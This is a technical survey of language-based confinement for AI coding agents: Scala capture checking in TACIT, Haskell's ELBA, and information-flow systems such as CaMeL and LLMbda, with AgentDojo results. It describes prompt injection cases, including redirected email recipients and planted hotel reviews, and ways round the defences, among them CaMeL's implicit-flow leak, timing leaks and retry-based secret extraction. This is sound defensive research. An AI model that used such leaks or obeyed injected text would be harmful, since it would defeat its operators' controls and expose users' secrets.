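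A value with a smaller set can take the place of one with a larger set:

```
Logger  <:  Logger^{out}  <:  Logger^{out, other}  <:  Logger^
```

The sign `<:` means "can serve as". A program can pass `note` to a function that accepts `String => Unit`, but the compiler rejects `note` where a function requires the pure type `String -> Unit`.

A capture set lists the values a function can use, while an effect row lists the kinds of action it can perform. Two functions that write to different files through the variables `a` and `b` therefore have different types, `String ->{a} Unit` and `String ->{b} Unit`. The type identifies only the variable, so the file path may still need a check at run time.

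Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* extends the idea to mutable data. A function that increments an outer variable `counter` has the type `() ->{counter} Unit`, so a pure function can't pass information out by storing it in an outer variable. Types can also separate reading from writing. A function that takes a `Buffer[T]` can only read the buffer, and must take a `Buffer[T]^` to append to it.

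### A permission that ends with its block

Code often needs a permission for one step only. TACIT, the system that Odersky and colleagues built, grants access to a folder for the length of a block of code. Suppose the model's code tries to keep that access by returning a function that reads a file later:

```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T   // 1

val reader = requestFileSystem("/work/contracts"): fs =>             // 2
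  () => fs.access("/work/contracts/a.txt").read()                    // 3
reader()                                                             // 4
```

- Line 1 declares the entry point, slightly simplified. It creates a `FileSystem` for the folder, passes it to the block and returns the block's result. `T` is the type of that result. Because `T` is also the type of the whole call, it has to make sense outside the block.
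- Line 2 makes the call and names the new capability `fs`. The name exists only inside the block.
- Line 3 doesn't read anything yet. It creates a function that will read the contract when someone calls it. The function's body uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`.
- Line 4 calls the function after the block has ended.

The compiler looks for a `T` that fits line 3. `() ->{fs} String` would fit, but `fs` doesn't exist outside the block. `() -> String` describes a pure function, and this one isn't pure. Even `() => String` fails, because outside the block "any capability" covers only the capabilities that exist there. The compiler therefore rejects the program before any of it runs.

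In LACUNA, Zhao and colleagues show the last case. They ask the model for a file reader of type `String => String` inside a block that supplies a capability called `io`. The model's code captures `io`, and the compiler reports "Capability io outlives its scope".

Without capture sets, the program would compile and reach line 4. The call there would fail at run time if the block had already closed the file. Otherwise, the call would succeed and the permission would outlast the block.

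Deleting `() =>` from line 3 fixes the code. It then reads the contract inside the block and returns a `String`, which may leave the block because it holds no capability. The block confines the permission but not the text, for which TACIT has a separate container.

Agents ran into these rules in TACIT's tests. One agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block, and the compiler rejected the list because each handle has the `FileSystem` in its capture set. Another wrote a harmless helper function, `describeFile(entry: FileEntry)`, and called it inside the block. The compiler rejected this too, because the plain type `FileEntry` describes a value that holds no capability. Changing the parameter's type to `FileEntry^` fixes the error.

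### How TACIT runs a snippet

TACIT is a server that existing coding agents, such as Claude Code, can use through MCP, a common protocol for offering tools to models. The agent itself doesn't have to be written in Scala. A code action goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the server a piece of Scala code.
2. The Scala compiler checks the code, including its capture sets, and any errors go back to the agent, as in LACUNA.
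3. Code that compiles runs in a Scala session, which can keep variables from one snippet to the next.
4. The code reaches files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library, and the server returns the output to the agent.

Variables can survive into the next snippet, but a permission can't, because its block has already ended.

Installing TACIT doesn't isolate an agent that still has other tools. Claude Code has its own tools for running commands and editing files, and a model can use those without going through TACIT. The project's page, lampepfl's *TACIT* (March 2026), therefore tells users to disable the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools.

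### Files, commands and hosts

The library has three entry points:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work/contracts") {
  println(access("/work/contracts/a.txt").read())
}
requestExecPermission(Set("git")) {
  println(exec("git", List("log")).stdout)
}
requestNetwork(Set("api.example.com")) {
  println(httpGet("https://api.example.com/status"))
}
```

Each creates a capability and lends it to the block. `access` needs a `FileSystem`, `exec` a `ProcessPermission` and `httpGet` a `Network`. The compiler checks that the code holds the right capability, and the library checks the actual path, command or host during the run:

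| What the model's code does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| calls `httpGet` outside any `requestNetwork` block | the compiler |
| returns a file handle from its block | the compiler |
| calls `requestFileSystem` inside a function that has to be pure | the compiler |
| opens `/work/.env` in the block for `/work/contracts` | the library, at run time |
| runs `rm` in the block for `git` | the library, at run time |
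| contacts another host in the block for `api.example.com` | the library, at run time |

The last three checks can run only after the program has computed the strings, so the snippet may already have changed something by then, as in Monty.

There is a larger gap, because the model writes the arguments too. The types don't prevent it from writing `requestFileSystem("/")` or `requestNetwork(Set("attacker.example"))`. By themselves, the three entry points make code declare what it will use, and somebody else has to decide what it may use. The settings documented in March 2026 included no outer limit on folders or hosts. By October they did, according to a copy of the project's page, Glama's *TACIT*:

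| The code names | The operator can set | If the operator sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| a folder | permitted folders | only the folder in which the server started |
| commands | permitted commands | any command that isn't on a built-in blocklist |
| hosts | permitted hosts | any host that the code names |

Only the first row shows isolation by default. If an operator forgets the third setting, the model's code can access the whole internet. ATC, a newer coding agent built on TACIT, denies access by default and lets the user grant it temporarily or for a session.

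The folder check follows links before it compares paths. It follows even links whose target doesn't exist yet, because writing through such a link would create the target. When code lists a folder, TACIT leaves out entries that lead outside the permitted folder.

### Model calls in TACIT

TACIT's `chat` function sends text to a second model, and fails until the operator configures that model. Any code can call `chat`, including code that must be pure, because it requires no capability. Odersky and colleagues chose this so that pure code can summarise confidential text, and they count the second model among the components that must be trusted. As a result, the types don't limit how often a loop calls `chat` or how much those calls cost.

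lampepfl's instructions for adding a database capability show how a programmer could change this. Applied to model calls, they give:

```scala
class ModelAccess(val maxCalls: Int) extends caps.SharedCapability

def requestModel[T](maxCalls: Int)(op: ModelAccess^ ?=> T)
                   (using IOCapability): T
def ask(prompt: String)(using ModelAccess): String
```

`ask` would compile only inside a `requestModel` block, and the library would count the calls at run time. Without `extends caps.SharedCapability`, the compiler doesn't track the value, so the code could use it outside the block. The operator would also have to cap `maxCalls`, since the model sets it.

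### Passing capabilities through every call

Programmers have long objected that capabilities are tedious. In a traditional capability system, the host gives every capability to the program's starting point, and the program passes each one through function calls to the code that needs it. If `main` calls `report` and `report` calls `save`, then `report` needs a parameter for a file it doesn't use, just to pass it to `save`. Converting an existing program can mean changing most of its functions.

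Scala has two answers. The first is the implicit parameter, which a function declares with `using` and the compiler fills in:

```scala
def save(summary: String)(using FileSystem): Unit =
  access("/work/summary.md").write(summary)

def report()(using FileSystem): Unit =
  save("Two clauses changed.")
```

`report` calls `save` without mentioning the `FileSystem`. The same mechanism lets the code in the three blocks above call `access`, `exec` and `httpGet` without naming a capability. This shortens the calls but not the signatures. If `save` later needs the network, the programmer has to add `using Network` to `report` as well, just as they would have to extend `report`'s effect row.

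The second answer is the global capability. Traditional systems forbid these, since any code could reach them. Odersky and colleagues argue that they become safe once types track them, and use two in their own version of the contracts task:

```scala
object Environment {
  val docs: DocBase = DocBase("/usr/local/contracts")
  val out: File = File("~/analysis/summary")
}
```

A function can write to `Environment.out` without taking an extra parameter, but its capture set then includes that name, so the compiler rejects the function wherever the program requires a pure one. A global object that uses another global object must declare this in a `uses` clause.

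"Safe" is too strong for code outside those places. Where a program accepts functions of type `String => Unit`, any of those functions may use `Environment.out`, so the global object acts as ambient authority over one file. That is acceptable here because a person wrote `Environment` and put only two resources in it. The model can use them but can't name a third, so this design is closer to default isolation than an entry point that lets the model choose the folder.

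### Safe mode

Capture sets are useful only if code can't get around them, and ordinary Scala offers several ways to do so. *Safe mode* is a restricted form of the language for code that nobody has reviewed. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six rules:

| Rule | The hole it closes |
|---|---|
| no unchecked casts or pattern matches | a cast could relabel a function that writes to `out` as a pure one |
| nothing from the module `caps.unsafe` | its features tell the compiler to stop tracking a value |
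| no `@unchecked` annotations | they switch off a check wherever the code places them |
| no reflection | code could look up a method by name during the run, when the compiler can no longer check it |
| capture checking always on, including for variables that change | otherwise a type without a capture set would prove nothing |
| only global objects that are safe themselves | a call to an ordinary library could have an effect that no type records |

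The last rule blocks the LACUNA snippet that deleted a contract and returned 3, because safe mode does not allow `java.nio.file.Files`. Safe mode allows most of Scala's own library, but not its global print functions.

A program under these rules can compute but can't affect anything outside itself. It can't even print its result, as the software company VirtusLab points out in an introduction to safe mode. Programmers therefore write libraries outside safe mode and mark them `@assumeSafe`, an annotation the model's code can't use. VirtusLab's example library lets code save a result to a file but not read files, so the agent never sees what it saved.

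Scala's documentation has an example that sends email only after the user agrees. Simplified, it is:

```scala
@assumeSafe
object CheckedMailer {
  def sendMail(mail: Email) =
    if userAgrees(mail) then Mailer.send(mail)
}
```

The model still cannot access `Mailer` directly. But the compiler trusts everything about a library marked this way, including its types. As written, `sendMail` requires no capability, so a function that sends email would count as pure, and only the user's answer could stop an email from being sent. Adding `(using IOCapability)` to `sendMail`, as TACIT does for `println`, would make the effect visible in its type. A related annotation, `@rejectSafe`, hides individual parts of a trusted library from code in safe mode.

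The sixth rule covers only global objects. The host can pass the code an object from any library as a parameter, so whoever passes it has to check what its methods allow. Monty's host functions need the same check.

Safe mode also permits exceptions, although they can reveal information. Code that handles a secret could divide by zero whenever the secret is true, and an observer would learn the secret from the crash. Scala's designers considered it impractical to use types to track every possible division by zero or memory shortage. A host can instead run the code inside `Try`, which turns an exception into an ordinary value. The compiler also stops exceptions from carrying capabilities.

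### What a user of TACIT has to trust

Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler (including its capture checking and safe mode), the runtime, TACIT's library and the optional second model that reads confidential text. They don't trust the model that writes the code. They also don't trust the agent program, because a model may have generated part of its setup. The reusable library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, which a person can review, but the compiler is much larger.

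Capture checking, the most important of these parts, is still experimental. In February 2026, Scala's documentation described it as "still highly experimental and unstable". The overview of tracked capabilities now describes it as quite mature and expected to become stable soon, though the finer checks on mutable data are still changing. TACIT uses nightly versions of the compiler, whose behaviour can change from day to day.

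The paper describes TACIT as compiling agents' code in safe mode, but according to the project's page in March 2026, TACIT still searched the code for forbidden patterns, and a switch to safe mode was only planned. A text search is weaker because someone has to think of every pattern in advance. For example, a programmer had to add `java.sql` to the list to protect a new database library. Glama's copy from October lists safe mode as on by default in one place and as optional in another, so an operator should set it explicitly.

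Computer-checked proofs cover the core of capture checking. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that an argument for all of safe mode is still to come, and they recommend also running TACIT inside a sandbox in case the runtime has a bug. Neither the types nor TACIT's defaults limit how long code runs. An operator can set a timeout, but a loop that only computes may keep running in the background after the timeout expires.

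Their reason for accepting an experimental feature is the lack of alternatives. They describe Scala 3 as the only production-ready language with capabilities tracked in types, which is true of the language but not yet of the feature. They also considered:

- another mainstream language, which would need capability tracking added from a weaker starting point
- E or its Java-based relative Joe-E, which have capabilities but check them only at run time, so a type can't require a function to hold none
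- a new language, which would need years of tools and examples before people could read it easily and models could write it
- Haskell, which can already require pure functions but has no built-in capabilities

For Haskell, they expect that programmers would need advanced type features to represent permissions.

### ELBA's path tokens

ELBA, the Haskell library from Zhou and colleagues, manages with a simpler technique. It has an effect type for file access, `RIO`, and a type `Path` whose values serve as permissions for a file or folder:

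```haskell
evalRIO  :: String -> RIO a -> IO a         -- run code with one root folder
(//)     :: Path -> String -> Path          -- narrow a permission
readRIO  :: Path -> RIO String
writeRIO :: Path -> String -> RIO ()
ls       :: Path -> RIO [Path]              -- list a folder
```

The library hides the function that creates a `Path` from nothing, just as it hides the one for `Trusted` bibliography entries. Every `Path` therefore descends from the root folder that the programmer chose when calling `evalRIO`. The model's code can't extend access beyond that folder, because `evalRIO` produces an `IO` value and the code must have a `RIO` type.

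Suppose `root` is the permission for the contracts folder, and the model's code tries three ways of reading a file:

```haskell
readRIO "/etc/passwd"                  -- compile error: a String is not a Path
readRIO (root // "a.txt")              -- works
readRIO (root // "../../etc/passwd")   -- compiles, but fails at run time
```

The compiler rejects the first line because it names a file without holding a permission for it. The third line has the right type, so ELBA has to catch it at run time. The `//` operator follows any links and rejects a result outside the starting folder.

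Zhou and colleagues compare this with the sandbox of an operating system, which confines a whole process to a fixed set of folders. A program can create, narrow and hand over a `Path` while it runs. An agent that holds `root` can give a second agent `root // "2025"`, and the second agent can't reach the folders for other years. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same approach could cover things other than folders, such as all the files on one branch of a code repository.

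What ELBA lacks is a capture set. `Path` is the same type whichever call to `evalRIO` the value came from, so the compiler would let a block return one as its result:

| What the code tries | TACIT | ELBA |
|---|---|---|
| open a file with the standard library | compile error | compile error |
| use a path outside the granted folder | run-time error | run-time error |
| return the permission from its block | compile error | compiles |

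An ELBA programmer can avoid the last problem by asking the agent for a `String` or `()`, since neither can contain a `Path`.

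## Controlling where data may flow

A block that returns only a `String` lets no permission escape, but the string may contain a whole contract. Suppose the contracts script may read one folder and send web requests to one address:

```
text = readFile("contracts/a.txt")            allowed: the script may read this folder
httpPost("https://api.example.com", text)     allowed: the script may contact this host
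```

Each line stays within its permission, but together they leak the contract. The effect row `{read, net}` permits both lines, as does a pair of capabilities for the folder and the host. Odersky and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes. An agent may have good reason to read a private file and to call its hosted model, but a sandbox that allows both also allows the file's text to end up in the prompt.

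Information-flow control attaches a *label* to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything computed from it. In the scheme that LLMbda's examples use, a label is a set that can contain `S` for secret and `U` for untrusted. A counterparty's contract has the label `{U, S}`, and the programmer's own prompt has the empty label `{}`. Two rules govern labels:

```
label(a combined with b) = label(a) ∪ label(b)
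data labelled ℓ may go to a destination labelled m only if ℓ ⊆ m
```

| Destination | Its label | May it receive the contract's text? |
|---|---|---|
| a public website | `{U}` | no, because the text is secret |
| a command on the user's machine | `{S}` | no, because an attacker may have written the text |
| the user's screen | `{U, S}` | yes |

A model call needs both kinds of label. The prompt leaves the machine, so the provider is a destination, like the website. An instruction hidden in the prompt may affect the answer, so the answer must carry the labels of everything in the conversation. In an ordinary agent, one conversation holds both the user's request and the documents. Once the agent has read a contract, every action it chooses is untrusted, and a rule against untrusted actions would block all its later actions.

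### Two models and a controller

An early remedy was to split the work between two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them. Willison's example is an email, but a contract works the same way:

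1. The user asks for a summary of the new contract, and the controller forwards the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model tells the controller to load the contract into `$VAR1`.
3. It then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the real text and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the answer as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
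5. The privileged model replies "Your summary: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen.

A hidden instruction in the contract reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only when the answer must come from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it does.

Willison called the design "pretty bad". A single mistake in the controller that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes all of the design's protection. The summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

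### CaMeL

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further weakness that researchers at Google DeepMind found. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

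DeepMind's answer was CaMeL. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any model has read the untrusted data. A version for the contracts might be:

```python
contract = read_file("contracts/new.txt")
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find the lawyer's address in [contract]",
                                output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Contract received",
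           body="We will reply by Friday.")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Here it records that `address` came from `contract`, which an outsider wrote. A policy for `send_email` can then require a trusted recipient. If the address is already on the user's list, the system sends the email. Otherwise, it can ask the user first.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the user's own machine can do it, and the provider of the larger model never receives the contract. But somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool.

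CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues describe a gap. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email inside `if balance > threshold`, because the condition depends on a secret. The following program spreads the same leak over three conditions (the variable `quiet` is a renamed helper):

```python
quiet = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold: quiet = False
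if quiet: rich = False
if rich: send_email("someone@example.com", "rich!")
```

| Line | If the balance is above the threshold | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| third | `quiet` becomes false, with a secret label | nothing changes, so `quiet` stays public |
| fourth | nothing changes, so `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| fifth | the email goes out | no email |

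The email reveals the balance, yet `rich` never gets a secret label. The interpreter labels a variable only when it runs an assignment, and this leak depends on an assignment that it skips. Fenton described this problem with tracking labels only while a program runs decades ago. LLMbda avoids it because its variables never change, and its conversation, which does change, has its own label.

### TACIT's Classified container

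TACIT, the Scala server for agents' code, keeps secrets in a container instead of labelling every value. A `Classified[T]` holds a secret of type `T` and has three methods:

| Method | What the caller supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `map` | `T -> U` | `Classified[U]` |
| `aggregate` | `Classified[U]` | `Classified[(T, U)]` |
| `reveal` | `CanAccess[T]` | `T` |

`map` applies a function to the content and puts the result in a new container. The arrow `->` requires a pure function, one with an empty capture set, so the compiler rejects any function that would print the content, write it to a file or send it over the network. `aggregate` puts the contents of two containers into one. `reveal` takes the content out, but it needs a permission that the agent's code doesn't have.

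With these methods, the contracts task could look like this:

```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/work/contracts") {
  val older = readClassified("/work/contracts/v1.txt")             // 1
  val newer = readClassified("/work/contracts/v2.txt")
  val changes = older.aggregate(newer).map((o, n) => diff(o, n))   // 2
  chat("Summarise what changed.", changes)                         // 3
}
println(summary)                                                   // 4
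```

- Line 1 returns a `Classified[String]`, because the operator has marked this folder as classified.
- Line 2 compares the two versions. `diff` is pure, so `map` accepts it.
- Line 3 sends the differences to a second model, which runs locally and which the user trusts. Given a container, `chat` returns its answer in a container as well.
- Line 4 prints to two channels. The user's terminal shows the summary, while the channel that feeds the agent's hosted model shows only `Classified(****)`.

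The container can leave the block because it holds no permission. If the user later asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `println(summary.map(_.length))`. The user sees the number, but the hosted model again receives only the asterisks.

The container also keeps hidden instructions away from the agent. An instruction hidden in a contract reaches only the local model, which has no tools and whose answer stays in the container. The hosted model, which writes the code, never receives the instruction. The types can't ensure that the local model retains nothing from one request to the next, so its operators have to.

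This protection limits what the agent can do with a secret. Suppose the user wants the agent to email a manager if the price has risen by more than 5%. The code can make that comparison inside `map`, but it can't send an email from there, and the code outside `map` that could send one can't see the result. A trusted library function would have to both make the comparison and send the email.

Such a rule is easier to express in CaMeL, because CaMeL's policies check actual values while the program runs. TACIT checks the code before it runs and allows it to use more of the language's features. An agent using TACIT can define functions, including recursive ones, and write generic code, whereas CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions.

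### A label that rises with each read

ELBA, the Haskell library for agents, borrows its labels from LIO, an older Haskell library that Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012) describe in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*. LIO gives the whole computation one *current label*. In *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015), this approach is called coarse-grained, because the current label covers every value in scope that has no label of its own. The rules are:

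```
read data labelled ℓ           L becomes L ⊔ ℓ, provided that L ⊔ ℓ ⊑ C
write to a place labelled m    allowed only if L ⊑ m
```

`L` is the current label, `⊔` combines two labels, and `⊑` means "may flow to". `C` is the *clearance*, an upper limit that the programmer sets in advance.

Zhou and colleagues give an example that reads a web page and then tries to write to a place reserved for the user's own data:

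```haskell
badWrite = do
  content <- httpGet "http://phony.com/data"
  writeToUser content
```

ELBA's labels record who may read the data and who may have influenced it. Only influence matters here, so the trace below simplifies a label to the set of outsiders who may have had a hand in the data:

| Step | Current label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| start | `{}` | |
| `httpGet` | `{} ∪ {phony.com} = {phony.com}` | the page is within the clearance, so the read succeeds |
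| `writeToUser`, which accepts only `{}` | `{phony.com}` | `{phony.com}` is not a subset of `{}`, so LIO stops the write with an error |

Replacing `content` with the fixed text "hello" would not help, because the page might still have influenced the decision to write. Putting that write before `httpGet` would work, because the label is still empty then.

LIO has a function called `toLabeled` because an agent that read one web page would otherwise soon be unable to do anything else. The function runs part of a program separately, lets the label rise there, and returns the result in a sealed container, so the outer program's label stays the same. For example, an outer agent can have a second agent read a web page and draft a message, then pass the sealed draft to a tool for sending messages. The tool checks the draft's label and the recipient before sending it.

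Zhou and colleagues point out that the dual-model pattern is a special case of this. Willison's quarantined model has no tools, whereas the second agent in ELBA may have them, and LIO checks each tool call against whatever that agent has read so far.

### The noninterference theorem

*Noninterference* is the exact property that labels should guarantee. Garby and colleagues stated it for LLMbda as follows in the first version of their paper:

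```
if    e₀ ~ₖ e₁    and    e₀ ⇓ C₀, V₀    and    e₁ ⇓ C₁, V₁
then  C₀ ~ₖ C₁    and    V₀ ~ₖ V₁
```

`e₀` and `e₁` are programs. The sign `~ₖ` means that two things differ only in parts whose label does not fit within `k`, and `⇓` means that a program finishes with a conversation `C` and a value `V`. If `k` is `{S}`, the programs may differ in anything labelled untrusted, but the theorem guarantees that if both finish, they agree on everything labelled trusted. An attacker therefore cannot change a trusted result by rewriting the untrusted email.

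Garby and colleagues tested this with a request to find an address in an email and send a meeting reminder to that address. They added a fake notice to the email saying that the meeting was cancelled. An agent with a single conversation sent a cancellation, while a CaMeL-style program written in LLMbda sent the reminder. The program's `send_email` function checks that the subject and body are not labelled untrusted, so by the theorem no email could have changed them.

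That check does not cover the recipient's address, which came from the untrusted email and has the label `{U}`, so an attacker could still redirect the reminder. The theorem guarantees that the labels are right, but the programmer has to decide which ones to check. The programmer also has to label the inputs. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as public and trusted, so if nobody labels the contracts, the theorem still holds but does not protect them.

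Besides assuming a deterministic model, the first version limited how programs could inspect labels. A program that can ask "is this value secret?" may learn something from the reply, because whether a value is secret can itself depend on a secret. The theorem therefore covered only programs that:

- never tested labels,
- used a single label besides the lowest one, or
- used tests that either stopped the program or labelled their own result.

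The current version covers every LLMbda program, including those with random model answers and code that the model writes during the run. It also has an `endorse` operation that marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that using `endorse` weakens the protection against untrusted data but not the protection of secrets. The proof assistant Lean has checked both theorems.

### Leak tests with TACIT

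Odersky and colleagues tested the `Classified` container on a Scala project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a confidential incident report, with 10 prompt injections each, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user was the attacker and either asked for the secrets outright or claimed to have authority to see them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in containers and once with them as plain strings. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

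| | Secrets in containers | Secrets as plain strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections resisted | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests resisted | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections resisted | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests resisted | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, ordinary tasks completed | 90.0% | 88.3% |

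Without containers, the outcome depended on the model. Sonnet refused nine of the 11 malicious requests, and MiniMax refused three. With containers, neither model leaked anything, which is what the types are meant to guarantee. This is good evidence that the implementation works. But the 10 injections were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well TACIT would resist someone searching for a bug in its compiler.

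The containers didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Sonnet even completed more with them, but Odersky and colleagues suspect this is an accident of the setup. With plain strings, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some of the data contains injected instructions. The table compares the share of tasks completed with the figures that CaMeL's own paper reports for the same models:

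| Tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system let one attack through in 1,926 attempts, so they are equally safe by this measure. Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable, but that description favors TACIT, because CaMeL did better in six of the eight comparisons, by more than 20 points in two. TACIT had one large lead, on travel with Gemini, because CaMeL failed almost completely there. CaMeL did not fail this way with the other model.

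### ELBA's worst-case test

Zhou and colleagues used AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which combine 21 user requests with five attacks to make 105 cases. Four recent models resisted every attack in both ELBA and CaMeL, even with the policies switched off, so the standard attacks were too weak to show whether the policies had any effect.

Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated an injection that always works. Whenever a second agent in ELBA was about to read injected text, they removed its real task and left only the text, so the agent had nothing to follow except the attacker's instructions. They ran the 105 cases seven times for each model, 735 runs in all:

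| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With policies on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs because an agent had opened a certain web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found no violation. The result is stronger evidence than the standard benchmark gives, because it doesn't depend on the models recognising an attack.

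ELBA's policy reduced the number of completed tasks by between a third and almost half. It lowers an agent's privileges to those of whatever source the agent has just read, which also stops the agent when the user wanted it to act on what it read.

Under the standard attacks and with policies on, CaMeL completed 22 to 30 of the 105 tasks, depending on the model and the kind of attack, while ELBA completed 40 to 52. With policies off, CaMeL completed 55 to 84 and ELBA 78 to 93. One reason for the gap is that CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything, whereas an ELBA agent can read a message and then decide what to do. The extra model calls make ELBA about three times as slow. The two systems also enforce different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

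Garby and colleagues found a similar drawback for CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it completed half as many with its policies on. Their own agent, which runs in LLMbda with the checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Labels that only rise

Part of the loss comes from *label creep*. A label spreads to everything the labeled data touches, and the basic rules never remove it. After enough steps, most of a program's data is labeled secret or untrusted, and the policies block most of the program's actions.

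Dividing the work among several agents helps, because each agent then carries only the labels of what it has read. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps by simulating groups of agents without any real model. Some tool calls produced secret data, and an agent that received secret data kept the secret label permanently. They measured damage as the share of tool calls that produced secret data or ran under a secret label.

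Three choices reduced the damage:

- direct connections between agents, so that secrets don't pass through agents that don't need them
- more agents, although the number of connections to monitor can then grow with the square of the number of agents
- giving all the tools that return secrets to a few agents

In one simulation with five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them secret, sending everything through a central agent led to about five percentage points more calls being marked secret than connecting the agents directly. But even the ideal arrangement left many calls under a secret label. The simulation assumes that every label always spreads, which a real system could sometimes avoid by tracking data more finely. Under that assumption, a program needs a way to lower labels in addition to a good arrangement of agents.

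*Declassification* means lowering a secrecy label, and *endorsement* means raising trust in a value. An agent may legitimately need either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the examples of releasing selected sensitive information and following instructions in outside documentation. It also discusses labels that estimate how much an output reveals about its inputs, instead of giving only a yes or no.

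If the quarantined model may only answer yes or no to "Has the price changed?", its answer can't contain an instruction. Willison's fixed categories rely on this, and FIDES, another system that labels agents' data, can let such restricted answers through. But an attacker who wrote the contract can still choose which answer comes back. A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a whole secret, so the program has to limit how many it lets through.

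### Leaks through timing and stopping

A program can reveal a secret without sending it anywhere. Stefan and colleagues give an example that, applied to a contract, would be:

```
if text contains "price increase":
    loop forever
```

Anyone who can tell whether the program finished learns whether the contract mentions a price increase. The LLMbda theorem does not rule out this leak, because it covers only runs that finish. TACIT permits it too, since a pure function inside `map` may loop forever. The function can also take longer for one answer than for the other, which reveals the answer to anyone who can time it.

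One run leaks very little this way, but repeated runs can leak much more. Garby and colleagues describe how this could happen in CaMeL, whose interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the outcome reaches the loop without a label. A program that tests a different part of the secret on each attempt can extract all of it, one bit at a time.

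LIO's clearance offers a partial defence. In Stefan and colleagues' example of a conference, a reviewer with a conflict of interest runs code with a clearance below the label of the disputed review. LIO then stops the code from reading the review, so the code can't leak its contents through timing. This works for data that the code doesn't need, but the contracts script has to read the contracts, so its host can only reduce the leak, for example by limiting retries.

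### Harm that the policy allows

Zhao and colleagues aim only to limit what injected text can do, and an attacker can still do harm within those limits. In TACIT, a hidden sentence can make the local model's summary false, and that summary then reaches the user through the channel meant for summaries.

The one attack that succeeded against TACIT on AgentDojo was of this kind. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, and someone had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its reply, including the recommendation, and AgentDojo counted that as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, because the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is a fair defence of the type system, but a user who trusts the quoted review may still change the booking.

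## External programs and the end of the language's guarantee

Types, capabilities and labels limit only the code that a language's own compiler or interpreter processes. When that code starts another program, such as Git or a shell, the operating system runs it as a separate process, usually with all the user's powers. TACIT's function for starting a program shows how little of this fits into a type:

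```scala
def exec(command: String, args: List[String])
        (using ProcessPermission): ProcessResult

case class ProcessResult(exitCode: Int, stdout: String, stderr: String)
```

Calling `exec` requires a `ProcessPermission` and returns a number and two pieces of text. `exec("git", List("log"))` lists earlier changes, and `exec("git", List("clean", "-f"))` deletes files, but both calls have the same type. The type also doesn't record where the output came from. If a command prints a confidential contract, the text arrives as a plain `String` rather than a `Classified[String]`.

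Odersky and colleagues list external commands among the things their guarantee does not cover. Once the code starts a process, they write, the guarantee is only as good as the list of allowed commands, and they recommend an additional sandbox wherever security is critical. Zhao and colleagues call process execution an escape hatch in LACUNA, because any code can start a program without holding a capability. Safe mode forbids such calls, but a task that needs Git then needs a trusted library function to start it, and that function again starts a process outside the guarantee.

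Agents that write code can compute in the language itself, so they need external programs less often than agents that have only a shell. They still need compilers, test suites and version control.

### Lists of allowed commands

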